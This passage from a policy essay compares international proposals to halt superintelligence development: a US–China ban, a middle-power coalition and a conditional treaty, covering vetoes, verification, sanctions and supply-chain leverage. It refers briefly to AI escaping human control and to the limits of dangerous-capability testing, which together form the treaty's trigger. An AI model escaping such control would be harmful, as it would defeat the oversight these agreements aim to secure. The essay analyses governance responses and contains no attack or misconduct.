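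MIRI thinks an outsider with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. This is plausible if the outsider had to make every advance itself, but less so if several outsiders shared their results or if developers had already published most of the methods needed before the halt.

### Bargaining, secrecy and the will to enforce

Other states would still have bargaining power under a two-member Council. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could demand seats in return for helping to keep chips from outsiders, and each seat would add a veto over later changes. The draft also gives them a reason to want seats, because even a sale of chip-making machines from one party to another would need the Council's approval. China could stop ASML from supplying a factory in South Korea, and the United States could stop it from supplying one in China.

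Cheating by a founder would be harder to expose than cheating by other members. A party could request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of themselves. Challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates with resident inspectors at declared sites, interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts. Scher and colleagues still list secret state projects inside member countries among the main ways the agreement could fail.

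Enforcement would also be expensive. MIRI concedes that even harmless outsiders need monitoring, and that small countries may stay out to avoid sharing the expense. It expects the founders to pay for most of this at first. Force would cost much more, and it would be especially dangerous against a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea, but if they are right about superintelligence, the coalition would have to stop every attempt to build it.

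Scher and colleagues also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often missing until an alarming near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger suddenly creates it. In another post, MIRI compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one China's Communists and Nationalists formed against the invading Japanese army. MIRI grants that the danger from superintelligence is less clear and less external than an invasion, but expects it to become clearer with time.

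In the meantime, Scher and colleagues suggest that the two governments build up to the agreement in stages. They would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential lists of data centres and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing resembles part of the second stage, but exchanging data centre locations would be a much bigger step.

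### Starting without either superpower

Another proposal would have middle powers act first. The case for it is that these countries have no good position in a race to superintelligence. None of them can compete seriously or stop the superpowers alone, and if they rely on an ally to win, they have to trust that ally to control its AI and respect their independence afterwards.

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This threshold keeps early signatories from provoking a superpower while they are still few. It also doesn't require any particular state to join, so no state has the kind of veto that 44 states hold over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

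The population requirement is harder for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together produce more than a quarter of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. To meet it, they would need India or several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The EU and India alone would barely meet both requirements, but they would lack Taiwan's chip factories and South Korea's memory makers.

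Members would accept limits on their own AI development, for which the designers suggest the verification rules in MIRI's draft. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of non-members' AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in its research, all the members would escalate together:

1. Stricter export controls.
2. Targeted sanctions.
3. Broad embargoes.
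4. Complete economic isolation.

In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Fixing the penalties in advance and imposing them together would make it harder for a superpower to retaliate against one country alone.

The designers hope that rivalry between the superpowers will eventually help, because as the coalition grew, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. The one that is behind in AI, probably China at present, would have more reason to join first because it would lose less from a halt. But if China joined a coalition that was imposing sanctions on the United States, members that rely on American protection might leave.

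The designers accept that timing is a serious weakness. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was two to five years away and would bring total victory, they might endure even complete isolation to get it. One designer thinks economic pressure could still delay the superpowers long enough for middle powers to develop a military deterrent, and that this deterrent would have a good chance of working. But most of these countries seem unlikely to risk their own destruction by threatening to attack American or Chinese data centres.

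### Picking off members one by one

Critics of the proposal object that the United States could pressure members individually. Suppose ten members each value the coalition's success at 100, and one departure would reduce its chance of success by five percentage points. Each member then gains 5 by staying. Members would stay if they equally split a total loss of 30 from American retaliation, because each would lose only 3, but a member that bore the whole loss would leave.

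The designers reply that the coalition could impose very heavy penalties on defectors, though the first version of the proposal didn't include them. In the example, a penalty of 30 would be enough to keep the threatened member in. This threat would be more credible than the self-defeating punishments in Barrett's model, but it would weaken with each departure because fewer countries would be left to impose the penalties.

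They also argue that the members must be deeply convinced of the danger. A government would be hard to bribe if it thought even a successful superintelligence would leave its country under permanent American control. Such conviction would protect the coalition's core, but Washington would presumably try to bribe the least convinced members first.

A recent dispute over ASML's machines gives some evidence of how a superpower deals with a single middle power. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its advanced "immersion" machines, which print circuits with deep-ultraviolet light. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials about the talks. The Dutch government imposed controls in 2023 and tightened them in 2024, even though China accounted for 70% of immersion machine sales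 that year.

Washington could have imposed the restrictions itself from the start, under a rule that lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. Former American officials told Dylan they had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML depends on American patents, software and parts, including a light source made in San Diego, so a Dutch embargo would have severely damaged ASML.

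Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading power can't easily replace what the middle power supplies, an embargo would hurt the leading power more than the supplier, and the supplier can withstand retaliation for long enough. Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that a country's place in the supply chain can give it much more power than one would expect from its diplomatic weight, and cites ASML's machines as a potential weapon.

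The Dutch case does not show what several suppliers could do together. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all stopped their exports, the United States would lose new machines, most of its advanced chips and much of its memory at once, which would easily satisfy Dylan's first condition. But all four rely on American military support, so the third condition would still be difficult to meet. The same evidence also supports the case for a US–China ban, because it suggests that Washington could bring reluctant suppliers into an agreement it supported.

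### Using chips to buy access instead

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that middle powers use their leverage differently. It thinks American companies are the most likely to build superintelligence, and it wants democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States compete with China. In return, they would demand continued access to the best AI for their companies and armed forces.

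They would threaten to supply China instead. They could also host data centres for American companies, invest in those companies and, much later, demand switches that would let them disable American data centres if Washington cut off their access. Forethought says they should also demand a pause if the United States appeared to be heading for total dominance, but expects that Washington might refuse. It also wants superintelligence to be designed to reject orders to attack other countries or take away their independence, but concedes that this would be extremely hard to verify.

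This plan would be hard to combine with a coalition for a halt. A threat to supply China might win access to American AI, but carrying it out would speed up China's development. Countries bargaining for access would also compete with one another for Washington's favour. One reader asked Forethought whether middle powers would stay together or make separate deals with the United States, particularly if only a few of them had large data centres.

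Forethought shares the coalition designers' concern about delay. As American AI improves, the United States may be able to replace what its allies supply, so a threat to withhold those supplies could stop being persuasive.

### A treaty that waits for danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Until then, they could continue to develop AI.

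The treaty should be easier to sign than a ban, because a government that doubts the danger expects to lose little. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the halt will ever be triggered, and that it would lose 50 from a halt, its expected loss is 5. The treaty makes agreement easier by postponing much of the difficulty of compliance until the trigger is reached. At that point the government would lose the full 50, and the leading developers may be close to an enormous gain.

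The signatories would also have to agree on when the danger had arrived. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose strict audits for models above a compute threshold. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues review proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP but leave the choice to further research. They note that nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI models reliable and comprehensive. A model that doesn't show a dangerous skill in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that does may still be unable to cause harm in practice. A government that wanted to continue development could therefore dispute the result.

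If every institute had to agree to a pause, one country could keep a dangerous project going by refusing. If a single institute could order a pause, China could stop a harmless American project, or vice versa. MIRI's draft instead requires inspectors from both countries to approve a large training run before it begins, so a veto by either country would stop development rather than let it continue.

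A late trigger would also leave more outsiders to deal with, because developers in other countries would keep getting close to the frontier by using open-weight models. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as new training. Scher and colleagues prefer an early halt partly for this reason.

Supporters wrote in the South China Morning Post that "once China and the US lead, the rest of the world will follow". Scholefield and colleagues describe how this could happen, based on an earlier proposal for an international body that would certify countries' AI rules. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both adopted such a system, most countries would have a strong reason to join. A state seeking a decisive military advantage might still stay out, and its absence would matter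 more than any other country's.

### Vetoes, spoilers and departures

| | US–China ban | Middle-power coalition | Conditional US–China treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop it from starting | United States, China | No single state | United States, China |
| Who could defeat it from outside | A state with many chips or, later, better methods | United States, China | Developers in other countries that are near the frontier when the halt begins |
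| If an ordinary member leaves | It must give up its large clusters, and the ban probably survives | The rest lose some leverage, and others may follow | Little changes unless it has advanced developers |
| If the United States or China leaves | The ban probably collapses | Neither is a member at the start | The other has little reason to halt |

The middle-power coalition is the easiest of the three to start, because no single government can prevent it, but both leading AI powers would begin outside it and be free to continue AI development. A ban founded by the United States and China would be harder to start, because it needs the two governments least willing to stop, but it would restrain nearly all frontier developers from its first day.

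The middle-power coalition would depend most on members that supply the chip industry. If the Netherlands left, for example, the others would lose control of ASML. It might matter less if a larger economy with no important role in chip production left.

The proposals could also follow one another. A conditional treaty might prepare the way for a ban, and pressure from middle powers might persuade the superpowers to negotiate one. But middle powers that had persuaded the United States and China to negotiate would be unlikely to agree to give them sole control of the rules. The Council would then need more members, each with its own veto.
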